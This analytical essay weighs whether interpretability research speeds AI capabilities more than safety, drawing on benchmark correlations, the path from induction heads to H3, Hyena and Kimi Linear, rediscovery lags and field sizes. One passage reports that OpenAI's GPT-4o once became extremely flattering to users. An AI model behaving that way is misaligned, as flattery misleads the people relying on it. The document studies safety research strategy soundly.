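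Ren and colleagues' calibration results show how much can depend on the choice of metric. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better. The first model scores better only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score can therefore mislead in comparisons between models. Ren and colleagues accept that it may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single fixed model, so it can still be suitable for before-and-after tests.

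A high correlation shows that the safety score tends to rise as developers build more capable models, whether or not any safety researcher helps. In the formula, that is a reason to lower f_s, the counterfactual share of the safety gain. The correlation does not show that safety research has a capability externality, and it provides no estimate of the acceleration A. Ren and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers turn to problems that will persist as models grow.

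The most thorough study of whether safety progress is separate from capability progress contains no data on interpretability. It excluded transparency because there were no well-established benchmarks for it. The models it covers date from 2024 or earlier.

### Later studies of safety benchmarks

Work from 2026 supports the general worry but makes the individual correlations look less reliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether each is safe. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but only 0.16 when the score counted just how often a model recognised safe records as safe. Whether R-Judge appears to measure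 capability can therefore depend on how the same answers are scored.

The results also depended on the number of models. That 0.16 was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with eighteen. When they drew seven models at random from the eighteen, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They describe all their analyses as exploratory.

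The 26 models in *Safetywashing* are a better sample than seven, but still a small one. A correlation of 0.4 across 26 independent models has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.7, and models from the same developer are not independent. Correlations near 0.8 would still count as high despite this uncertainty, but the paper's 0.4 cutoff between low and high is much less reliable.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. Agreement was often weak for safety concepts. Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy score is often the only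 bias result companies report when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had found a related pattern in 2024. Scores on BBQ questions whose context settles the answer had a correlation of 0.77 with capabilities, while scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −0.37.

### Are safety and capabilities single quantities?

Every ratio or plot of safety against capabilities treats safety as one number and capabilities as another. This is much better supported for capabilities than for safety. Ren and colleagues' single component captured most of the differences between models, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a single score per model predicts benchmark results well. It also describes exceptions, including a second component that is high for models that are strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, which is common among Anthropic's Claude models.

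Safety is harder to reduce to one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying factor accounts for 47% of the variation and fits the data poorly, while three factors account for 77%. Models that score well on the refusal benchmarks also tend to refuse too much. High scores on two other benchmarks, which test harm that depends on context, do not come with this trade-off. A method that made a model refuse more would therefore look good or bad for safety depending on which benchmarks a researcher put in the numerator. None of the three factors has an established link to the probability of catastrophe, which S is supposed to measure.

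The forum post *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* applies the objection to interpretability. Its author had increasingly heard that interpretability might speed up capabilities more than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and thought this claim combined several questions. The post distinguishes improvements within the current paradigm, such as better training settings or small changes to an existing architecture, from the discovery of a new paradigm, such as a much better architecture. It also distinguishes between kinds of interpretability research, since work on transformer circuits and work on superposition could have very different effects.

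The author guessed that most interpretability research was poorly suited to improvements within the existing paradigm, because engineers already try out small changes faster than the tools of the time could help them. The post includes a counterexample from another forum user, who noted that tools for visualising a training run often do shorten that cycle. The author was less sure about new paradigms and described a harmful scenario in which an interpretability team publishes a result that happens to suggest how to improve performance. Capabilities researchers, who had regarded the field as an academic curiosity, then take it up in large numbers and find it far more productive than their old methods. The author cautioned that even then the true acceleration could be smaller than it looked, because those researchers would have made progress some other way.

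A capability benchmark can detect a small improvement within the current paradigm soon after someone makes it, but not a new paradigm that a finding might inspire several years later. A research programme could therefore show almost no capability gain in every test its researchers ran, even if most of its expected harm came from one unlikely discovery.

A funder can still reach a single judgement about a project after separating the two quantities, because the formula counts every effect as a change in the probability of catastrophe. But the funder has to estimate the effects separately before adding them. For a circuit-analysis project, the funder has to estimate three things that a ratio of two benchmark scores doesn't measure: how much the tools would help engineers who tune existing models, how likely the findings are to suggest a new architecture, and which dangerous behaviours the tools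 would catch.

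## Would other researchers have found the same insights anyway?

A finding may suggest a better architecture, but it does little to speed up AI if another laboratory was about to find the same thing. The formula accounts for this with the counterfactual shares, f_s for the safety gain and f_c for the acceleration, but so far their values have been invented. One way to estimate them is to use the rediscovery lag, which is how long someone else would have taken to find the same insight.

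### What the lag limits

An insight that others would reach in two months brings capabilities forward by at most two months. Without the research, engineers would get the insight two months later, but the rest of their knowledge would also have had two more months to improve. They could then build anything that engineers with the research could have built two months earlier. In the formula, f_c·A therefore can't be larger than the lag. For a finding that would be worth six months of progress if nobody else ever made it, a two-month lag means that f_c is at most a third.

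An early discovery can speed up progress by much less than the time others would have taken to make it. Once others have the insight, they may catch up completely, except for whatever people built or funded in the meantime because they had it early. If one team found a design trick in 2022 that another would have found in 2023, the earlier discovery might make no difference to a system that arrives in 2030.

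Even so, a short lag doesn't rule out net harm. In the earlier invented example, the safety gain could offset only a quarter of a month of acceleration, far less than a two-month lag. The average lag also matters more than the typical one. Suppose others would have found nine insights after one month and a tenth only after five years. The average lag is 6.9 months, and the tenth insight accounts for 87% of the total. Someone who says "others would have found it soon" could be right about nine of the ten findings and still overlook most of the possible acceleration.

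### Simultaneous discovery in science

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus. They argued that discoveries depend heavily on existing knowledge, and so become likely at a certain time no matter who is working. In 1961 Robert Merton went further. He thought that independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that others would also have made many of the discoveries that only one person made, if they hadn't stopped when they saw the result in print.

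A list of multiple discoveries is weak evidence about the typical lag because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. Merton's point about abandoned work suggests a bias in the opposite direction. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein partly avoided the problem by using the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit a protein's structure before they publish it. The deposits show which teams were in a race, including those that lost. Most of the losing teams published anyway, and their papers received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners' papers.

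Structural biologists often know which proteins are worth solving, so they race to solve them, but interpretability researchers often don't know what they are looking for. Nobody could have raced to find induction heads before someone thought they might exist. Other researchers would therefore probably take longer to find a new concept independently than to find its applications, where the goal is already clear.

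### From induction heads to H3

The best-documented case of interpretability contributing to capabilities work began with the induction-head research of Olsson and colleagues. In a transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows as n², where n is the length of the text. State space models instead update a fixed-size summary at each token, and engineers can train them with a method whose computation grows as n log n. For a text of 1,000 tokens, n² is about 100 times as large as n log n, and for 64,000 tokens it is about 4,000 times as large.

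By 2022 state space models did well on audio and other long sequences but poorly on language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two small artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a special token appears in the middle of a sequence and again at the end, and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs of keys and values and then one key again. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, the right answer is 2. They trained two-layer models of each design and measured accuracy:

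| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 (the new design) | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

The two existing state space designs, Gated State Spaces and S4D, had trouble recalling what came after a particular token and comparing tokens in different places. H3 addresses both problems by combining two state space models through multiplication. One keeps a short record of the latest tokens, and the other can hold information for the rest of the text. When the "2" arrives in the example, the short record shows that the previous token was "a", and a multiplication stores the 2 long-term under the key "a". When "a" appears again at the end, another multiplication retrieves the 2. The pair of attention heads in a transformer works similarly, with one head recording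 the previous token and the other searching those records.

Fu and colleagues describe their tasks as inspired by the induction-head research, and cite its argument that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning. Their sketch of how attention solves associative recall also follows a construction by Olsson and colleagues.

Fu and colleagues got the reduction in compute from n² to n log n from existing state space models. Interpretability gave them a reason to think that two toy tasks would show why the more efficient designs were worse at language. The tasks were only partly new, since they credit associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They took the multiplications in their design from linear attention, an older way of reducing the compute attention needs.

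### How much did H3 add?

Fu and colleagues also trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text, which allows a rough estimate. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
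| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6. Without attention layers, H3 narrowed the gap to the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4. In the right-hand column, which shows hybrids with two attention layers, the H3 hybrid beat the transformer by 1.0 point, but a hybrid using Gated State Spaces, an earlier design by other researchers, beat it by 0.8. On this measure, only about a fifth of the H3 hybrid's advantage depended on H3. This is probably because two attention layers can do most of the looking-up that the older design did badly, so H3's improvements matter less.

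This is one comparison at one small size, so it doesn't establish a fifth as the value of f_c. But it suggests that people willing to keep some attention layers could have had most of the benefit without the induction-head research.

### Hyena and the use of recall tests

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), who included several of the H3 researchers, continued that work in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They removed attention entirely and alternated two operations that take little compute, a filter as long as the text and multiplication by signals computed from the input. They also made the recall tests much harder. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena's accuracy was 97.2% and H3's was 0.6%.

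At 355 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens. It ran 100 times faster than a highly optimised version of attention at 64,000 tokens, but slower on texts shorter than roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. If other improvements halve the computation needed for a given performance every eight months, a 20% saving equals about two and a half months of progress. That would be a sizeable value of A for two papers, but only if the saving held for far larger models and if companies used the design.

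The Hyena team gave interpretability less exclusive credit than the forum discussion might suggest. In its full acknowledgement on the blog of the Ermon Group, a Stanford lab involved in the work, the team credited three kinds of research. These were advances in long-sequence models, better ways of building long filters, and finally "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers", including the induction-head paper. The team said Hyena "would not have been possible" without them, but such a generous acknowledgement is poor evidence that this is literally true.

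The tests may have been the lasting contribution. Poli and colleagues found that designs ranked the same on their small tasks as on real text, so an engineer could reject a bad design using little compute. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) turned this into a general method, using a set of small recall, memorisation and compression tasks on which a model can be trained in minutes. Here interpretability advances capabilities by making iteration faster, although the engineers are testing outputs and don't need to look inside any model.

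### Did such designs reach leading models?

In 2023 most people on the forums doubted that any of this would matter. The post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, and that architectures of this type were unlikely to become the state of the art. Chan replied that he knew of no real capability advance that had come from work claiming such inspiration, and especially none that had survived scaling up. H3 was also one of the reasons he and Hobbhahn had written their post on publication. Chan cautioned that because so few capability ideas last, we learn little from each failure, and that one success could have a very large effect.

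The prediction about the type of architecture now looks wrong. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Some of its layers use ordinary attention, and others use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size. The hybrid did better on every task tested than a model trained in the same way with full attention throughout. It also needed up to 75% less memory for stored context and generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

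Moonshot then used the design at full scale in a successor model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). In K3, 69 of 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, and the K3.1 Pro update of November 2026 keeps all 69. In August, Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that K3 had established itself as the leading open model. Raschka also describes the same kind of layer in GLM-5.3-Flash, and *FlashQLA* (2026) cites code that Alibaba's Qwen team published for running a closely related layer, Gated DeltaNet, more efficiently. We don't know whether the leading closed models use anything similar, because their developers don't publish the designs.

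None of those models uses H3 or Hyena itself. Kimi Delta Attention extends Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, which researchers had published by 2020, two years before the induction-head paper. The 2023 doubters seem to have been wrong about alternatives to attention that need less compute but, judging by public models, right about H3 and Hyena.

Interpretability research helped popularize recall tests, and engineers working on a family of designs now in very large models still use them. *MDN* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention as "specifically optimized for associative recall" and treats a recall test with many keys as highly predictive of language performance. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) reuses the same test from the Gated DeltaNet experiments, and *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) adds a long-range induction-head test.

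Other researchers would probably have adopted the associative recall test soon anyway. The 2016 paper that Fu and colleagues cite for it was about "fast weights", a form of short-term memory closely related to linear attention, so people working on linear attention had the test in their own literature. Six years passed before anyone used it to repair a state space model, but there had been little to repair until late 2021, when S4 made state space models competitive on long sequences. A lag of several months to a year or so seems reasonable for the main idea, and a lag of many years would be hard to defend.

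Other evidence would also have supported the hybrids. In the *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) experiments, every hybrid of attention with a fixed-memory layer had higher average accuracy than the attention-only transformer. That fits the 2022 result for Gated State Spaces. If many combinations work, engineers don't need a particular insight to find one that does.

### Three more cases

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks the list of capability gains from interpretability could be very long. Besides H3, he names an image classifier from 2013, extra "register" tokens that improved image transformers, and studies of how attention behaves. He also counts informal, ad hoc analysis of models as interpretability. By that definition the field deserves a lot of credit, but much of it belongs to engineers who were already trying to improve their models. Funders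 of safety research don't influence whether those engineers look inside their own networks.

The image classifier is the oldest of these. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to visualise what each layer of a network responded to, and applied it to AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The pictures showed that the first layer was scanning images too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus made its filters smaller and moved them in smaller steps, and the share of images whose correct label was not among the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. OverFeat, another strong entry in 2013, used a similar first layer, but Fergus co-authored that paper too, so it may not have been an independent discovery. Still, engineers routinely vary filter size, and the gain was large enough to notice by trial and error, so researchers would probably have found the improvement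 soon without the visualisations.

In the case of attention sinks, there is direct evidence that other researchers would soon have found the same insight. To generate a long text, a language model stores a record of every earlier token, which fills up memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but quality collapses when the first few tokens drop out. In September 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues explained why. An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention, and when nothing earlier is relevant, many heads put the surplus on the opening tokens. Keeping four of those tokens along with the recent ones was enough to make generation stable over 4 million tokens, and it was up to 22 times faster than repeatedly recomputing the recent text. About a month earlier, Chi Han and colleagues had published a method that also kept the opening tokens and the recent ones. If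 either team had done nothing, the field would have lost a few weeks. Both teams were trying to make models handle longer texts, so efficiency researchers made this discovery themselves.

Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy relevant facts from far back in a long text. In April 2024, Wenhao Wu and colleagues, including Guangxuan Xiao, reported that these heads make up less than 5% of the heads in the models they studied. In October 2024, Xiao and others published DuoAttention, a method that keeps the full memory for retrieval heads and a short one for the rest, cutting the memory needed by up to a factor of 2.55. But in October 2023, Suyu Ge and colleagues had published a compression method that sorted heads by how they used the text and gave each kind its own storage rule. The main engineering idea therefore came before the interpretability result, which probably improved the sorting.

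### One team or the whole field

These cases suggest that a single paper often makes little counterfactual difference, but they are much weaker evidence about the field as a whole. Suppose two teams find the same trick within a month of each other, and both got the idea from an earlier study of attention. Cancelling one team's project would have delayed the discovery by at most a month, but without the earlier study, both teams might have taken a year longer.

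Ten teams could each have made little difference to capabilities, because the others would soon have found the same insights, even if the field as a whole sped up capabilities considerably. A short rediscovery lag is therefore a safer guide for someone deciding whether to start a project than for a historian judging interpretability as a whole. A funder large enough to change the number of teams is somewhere in between.

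### The same discount for safety findings

Rediscovery reduces the credit for safety gains too. If someone else would have built a detector for deceptive behaviour a year later, the research made that detector available a year sooner. This matters a great deal if a dangerous system appears during that year, and much less if it appears afterwards, when the benefit depends on what researchers built with the extra time.

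In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one participant could think of only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability, activation additions, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Others replied that a second group had developed a very similar technique, inference-time intervention, at about the same time. That group had drawn on a study of a network trained to play Othello. The second technique is further evidence that interpretability leads to safety methods, but it also makes it less likely that either project was necessary.

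A safety finding can also lose its counterfactual value when another method solves the same problem. Potts, who is enthusiastic about interpretability, believes that safety gains have come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. He cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which at one point became extremely flattering to users. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it without analysing the model's internals. For such problems, f_s should be low even if nobody else would have found the interpretability result.

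The discount may not be as large for safety as for capabilities. The participant who named activation additions thought interpretability was harmful overall, partly because alignment is harder than improving capabilities and fewer people work on it. Another reply argued that this difficulty counts in interpretability's favor. One more way to reach a goal may not help at all if there are already several easy ways, but a single workable approach to a hard goal can be extremely valuable. This argument gives a reason to expect a low f_c, since many researchers work on capabilities, and a high f_s, since few work on safety.

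The difference between the two shares can determine whether an insight's net value is positive or negative. The hypothetical general insight had a net value of −0.25 points when both shares were 0.5. If f_s is 0.9 and f_c is 0.1, the safety gain is 0.09 points and the harm is 0.06, so the net value becomes +0.03.

That reply works best for safety findings that nobody can sell. Companies want models that are truthful and easy to steer, so commercial researchers would probably soon have found ways to build them. They have less reason to look for a trigger hidden in a model that otherwise works well, or for deception that no customer has noticed. The most commercially useful safety findings are therefore likely to have the lowest f_s, and a researcher who wants to make a difference should be wary of counting them at full value.

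### Automated research and shorter lags

AI systems that do research could shorten the time it takes to rediscover an insight by trying more ideas each month. They would also have read much the same literature, making it more likely that several of them would arrive at the same idea. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) uses a method that suits this question. It divides a human team's idea into elements, such as the problem, the limits of earlier work and the reason for the new approach, and checks whether an AI system's own idea contains each one. The wording can differ, but general similarity is not enough for a match.

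To estimate the lag from such a comparison, researchers would have to give a system only the literature from before a discovery and make sure its training data excluded the discovery. They could then ask, for instance, whether a system that knew about state space models and the 2016 recall task, but not about induction heads, would propose something like H3. A match would show that the idea was within reach, but not that anyone would have chosen to test it from among hundreds of other proposals.

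Suppose automation makes all AI research four times faster. A twelve-month lag would shrink to three months, which lowers the limit on how many months a finding can accelerate progress. But AI would advance four times as much in each month, so losing a month could mean losing more preparation than it does now. Unless laws and institutions also speed up, c would rise as the lags fell, and the harm from a given finding might hardly change.

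Automated systems might also rediscover capability insights faster than safety insights. A system can score a new architecture by its perplexity or its accuracy on recall tests, and then try again. Safety research has fewer trusted measures, and transparency had no established benchmarks when Ren and colleagues did their study. If automated systems do rediscover capability insights faster, f_c will fall further than f_s, which favours doing interpretability research. The same systems could also exploit a published finding more thoroughly by testing it in hundreds of designs at once. That would raise A, but the acceleration still could not exceed the lag.

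## The argument from the small size of the field

With tens of thousands of people trying to make AI more capable, somebody will find most of the useful ideas whether or not interpretability researchers help. These numbers are also the basis of the simplest argument in favour of interpretability research, which has three premises:

- Few people work on interpretability, and very many work on capabilities.
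- What a field achieves is roughly proportional to the number of people in it.
- An interpretability researcher does much more for safety than for capabilities.

If all three are true, interpretability adds a noticeable amount to safety and almost nothing to capabilities.

The most direct version of this argument comes from a 2023 comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* The commenter thought secrecy norms were bad on balance, and also argued that publishing does a lot of good for relative progress because there are "so few people working on interp, and so many people working on capabilities." In the commenter's view, anyone who disagreed would need a strong reason to think interpretability was especially useful for capabilities, and the field's record offered none. The comment was about publishing, but the same reasoning applies to doing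 the research.

### Counting the two fields

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the best recent count, but it covers only the safety side. It lists 67 active organisations doing technical safety research, with the equivalent of about 604 full-time staff. It labels ten of them as interpretability organisations, with 122 staff in total, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at Goodfire.

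For each organisation, McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what he calls an intuitive guess. He also gave each organisation a single label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team is part of a group of 30 that he labels "miscellaneous".

The total is probably too low. One reader noticed that McAleese kept revising his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the true current figures might be 50% to 100% higher than his estimates. McAleese replied that the revisions came partly from a simpler model, which assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff. An academic whose group he had put at 10 people counted about 18, and said that many researchers do safety work at institutions that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. Doubling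 the 122 gives 244, and a generous count of academics and students might bring the number to 500.

The number of capabilities researchers is much less certain. In a 2023 essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner guessed that there were about 100,000, and mentioned that one machine learning conference had 30,000 attendees. But people at such conferences include students, safety researchers and engineers whose work will never affect the most advanced models. If only 5,000 people are improving those models, there are about 40 for each of McAleese's 122 interpretability researchers. Using Aschenbrenner's figure, there are about 800 for each.

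The imbalance may be growing. McAleese estimates that the number of technical safety researchers rises by 21% a year. A reader who compared this with data on capabilities researchers thought that group was growing by 30% to 40% a year. At those rates, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would double in five to ten years.

Counts of papers also show a large gap. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022 was about safety, which it defined broadly. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290. But most of those papers will not make leading models more capable.

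Spending is harder to compare. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Goodfire raised $50 million from investors in 2025, a hundredth as much, and that money may have to last several years. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind use their employers' computers, and neither company publishes the cost.

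So the first premise is true by any of these measures, even though there could be 40 or 800 capabilities researchers for each interpretability researcher.

### From headcount to hours

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 500 people work on interpretability and 50,000 on capabilities, and each interpretability researcher adds a tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. The 500 then contribute as much as 50 capabilities researchers, which speeds up capabilities progress by 0.1%. Over a year, that brings capabilities forward by about nine hours.

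Nine hours is about 0.012 months. If each month of lost preparation raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, as in the earlier examples, nine hours raises it by about 0.0024 points. The real acceleration could be smaller, since people in a large field often duplicate each other's work. If progress grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, the acceleration would be about four and a half hours.

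Interpretability makes up a much larger share of safety research, about a fifth of technical safety staff in McAleese's count. If these people are as productive as their colleagues, their work offsets nine hours of acceleration provided that a year of all technical safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.012 points. Few funders of safety research would find that hard to believe.

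But a single finding can matter more than all the rest. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that interpretability researchers will make one discovery that brings capabilities forward by a month. The expected speedup is 0.05 months, or about 37 hours, which is roughly four times the contribution of all the ordinary work. Hyena could have brought capabilities forward by about two and a half months if it had worked as well at full scale and companies had adopted it, so a month is not an extreme assumption.

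The total is now about 45 hours, or 0.5% of a year's progress, from a group 1% as large as the capabilities field. On average, then, an interpretability researcher contributes about half as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher, and not a tenth. Anyone who accepts the 5% chance has to give up the original figure. The table shows how much depends on it, with the same 500 and 50,000 people:

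| Contribution to capabilities, relative to a capabilities researcher | Acceleration per year | Harm at 0.2 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 53 minutes | 0.00024 points |
| One tenth | 9 hours | 0.0024 points |
| One half | 44 hours | 0.012 points |
| Equal | 3.7 days | 0.024 points |
| Five times | 18 days | 0.12 points |

Headcounts alone can't tell us which row is right.

### How much does an interpretability researcher add to capabilities?

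The commenter who made the argument chose a row near the top because someone who isn't trying to improve a neural network's performance will probably not do it by accident, given how hard it is and how many people are trying. The commenter thought the same about researchers who prove theorems about machine learning.

An opponent in the same discussion said that if they wanted to build advanced AI as fast as possible, they would do a good amount of interpretability research and try to hire Chris Olah. They considered his work more promising for that purpose than over 95% of academic machine learning research. Another participant called interpretability "unusually impactful capabilities work", a description that would put it near the bottom of the table.

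These opinions are closer than they sound. If most academic papers barely improve leading models, research can be more useful than 95% of them and still contribute only a tenth as much as an average engineer at a leading company.

The two main opponents discussed a bet on whether any of Olah's interpretability articles would be among the ten most recommended readings in a survey of good machine learning engineers. The sceptic put the probability at about 20%, or odds of four to one against. The other person wanted odds of two to one in their own favour, which makes sense for anyone who thinks the probability is above a third. They agreed that university courses often assign Olah's articles, but the sceptic thought teachers chose them because they were interesting and well presented. A survey would have been cheap and would have given some evidence of how many engineers the research reaches,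 though not of whether it improved their models.

They also argued about Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. The person worried about interpretability had heard many deep learning researchers name him as an influence, although he did not seem to be trying to advance capabilities. The sceptic doubted that he accounted for even 0.1% of the variation in capabilities. But even 0.1% would be 50 times the average share, which is 0.002% with 50,000 researchers. Ten people with that much influence in interpretability would contribute ten times as much to capabilities as the first calculation's estimate for all 500.

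The discovery of induction heads led to H3 and Hyena and, according to Potts, to BASED, another efficient language model design. One team's paper therefore accounts for much of the known influence of interpretability on language model architectures, while a typical interpretability researcher has probably had no effect on capabilities.

Both sides used nuclear physics as an analogy. The physicists who first studied fission were very few and were not trying to make weapons, but the Manhattan Project later employed over 100,000 people to apply what they had found. The sceptic replied that it can be right to withhold a specific dangerous result, but withholding physics in general because it might help with a bomb would achieve almost nothing. A well-known example of a withheld result is a 1940 measurement showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many of them, which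 made it suitable for reactors. The physicists who kept it secret could see how it would be used, whereas an interpretability researcher may not realise that a finding will inspire a better architecture.

### Most potential users work on capabilities

The imbalance between the fields can also be an argument against publishing. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that most machine learning researchers either want to improve capabilities or have career reasons to do so. Most readers of a widely circulated finding are therefore more interested in capabilities than in safety, although safety researchers may read it more carefully.

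Suppose that 40% of the 500 interpretability researchers can use a new finding, but only 2% of the 50,000 capabilities researchers can. That makes 200 people in interpretability and 1,000 in capabilities. The two groups would be the same size if only 0.4% of capabilities researchers could use the finding.

The forum participant who cited activation additions judged interpretability harmful overall partly because of this imbalance. The participant also claimed that far more papers, and better ones, had used interpretability to improve capabilities than alignment, but gave no count.

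James Payor, commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had been quite harmful. In his view, it had attracted people to interpretability but had also inspired people to look for better architectures, such as Hyena. He preferred to invite suitable researchers to workshops rather than publicise results to everyone. Another participant was surprised that Payor saw so little benefit, since drawing many researchers into useful interpretability work could be a huge gain.

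Even if interpretability researchers produce few capability insights, capabilities researchers could exploit the ones they do produce. The large number of capabilities researchers increases the harm from a published insight, because more people can exploit it. It also reduces the harm, because with so many people working on capabilities, someone else would probably have found the insight sooner. If capabilities researchers are already looking for an insight, such as a better filter size, the reduction may cancel most of the increase. The dangerous insights are those that thousands of engineers could use but none would have looked for.

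The number of people who read a paper also matters less than whether the right ones do, because safety gains and capability gains spread differently. One team with enough computing power can improve the leading models by adopting a better architecture, even if every other reader ignores it. A tool for detecting deception does the most good if every company with dangerous models uses it.

Some of those users work at the same companies as the researchers. Anthropic and Goodfire employ more than half of the 122 people in McAleese's interpretability group, and both could use the findings commercially. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* warns that leading AI companies will use interpretability tools to improve their products, and that commercial incentives push idealistic researchers towards safety work that has such uses. If so, companies may have hired many of these researchers partly because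 their work helps capabilities, and the figure of a tenth would be too low.

One participant in the 2023 discussion guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to help the company's capabilities work. Another said they would be surprised if managers set the team's research directions for that purpose, and expected the company to influence the team mostly through hiring and culture. The first then explained that they mainly meant a wish to do work that colleagues found exciting. Neither offered evidence from inside the team.

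### A large share of safety, a small share of capabilities

In the example, interpretability contributes 0.1% or 0.5% of capabilities progress and about a fifth of technical safety research. These percentages are shares of different totals, so the gap between them doesn't show that interpretability helps safety far more than capabilities. Percentages also make contributions to small fields look large. If one person in the world studies a certain safety problem, a second person doubles the field, however little either of them achieves.

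Suppose a year of interpretability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 points and brings capabilities forward by 45 hours. If losing a month of preparation raises that probability by 0.2 points, the acceleration adds about 0.012 points, and the research is harmful on balance. If losing a month adds only 0.01 points, the acceleration adds about 0.0006, and the research is clearly worth doing. The two fields are the same size in both cases and only the value of a month differs, so the argument from size needs an estimate of that value, even though it seemed to do without one.

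We also can't assume that interpretability produces a fifth of the safety gains just because it has a fifth of the staff. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda argued that mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research. If he is right, another researcher would usually do more for safety in a different area. That wouldn't make interpretability harmful, but its safety benefits would be smaller than its share of the staff suggests.

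The argument from size still gives a good reason to expect very little acceleration from a typical project with no obvious use in capabilities. It is weaker for research on general principles of how networks learn or store information, because one result might affect every model. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly rate basic insights as riskier to publish than probes or a description of one more circuit.

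### Counting research agents

Comparing headcounts will make less sense as AI systems do more of the research, because it is unclear how many people an AI agent should count as. Suppose one company runs 20,000 agents on capabilities research. If each counts as one person, the capabilities field in the example grows from 50,000 to 70,000, and interpretability's contribution falls from 0.1% to about 0.07%. But the agents could be worth only a few hundred people, since copies of one model may keep trying the same ideas and have to share a limited number of computers for their experiments. If they are very capable and work around the clock, they could be worth far more than 20,000.

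A company can also reassign agents much faster than people. If it moved a tenth of its 20,000 agents to interpretability, those 2,000 agents would outnumber the 500 human researchers four to one. The field could stop being small within a week, and shrink again a week later if the company wanted the computing power for something else.

Agents built to automate interpretability research might also be able to do capabilities research. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo worries that an organisation called Resolution will produce a lot of capabilities progress by trying to automate alignment research, because automated alignment researchers and automated capabilities researchers are "such similar things to aim for". Ngo was also unhappy that Resolution had withdrawn a job offer, but the concern is reasonable on its own. An agent that can form hypotheses about a network, write the code to test them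 and interpret the results has most of the skills needed to improve the network. A team that builds such agents for interpretability may therefore advance capabilities more through the agents themselves than through anything the agents discover.

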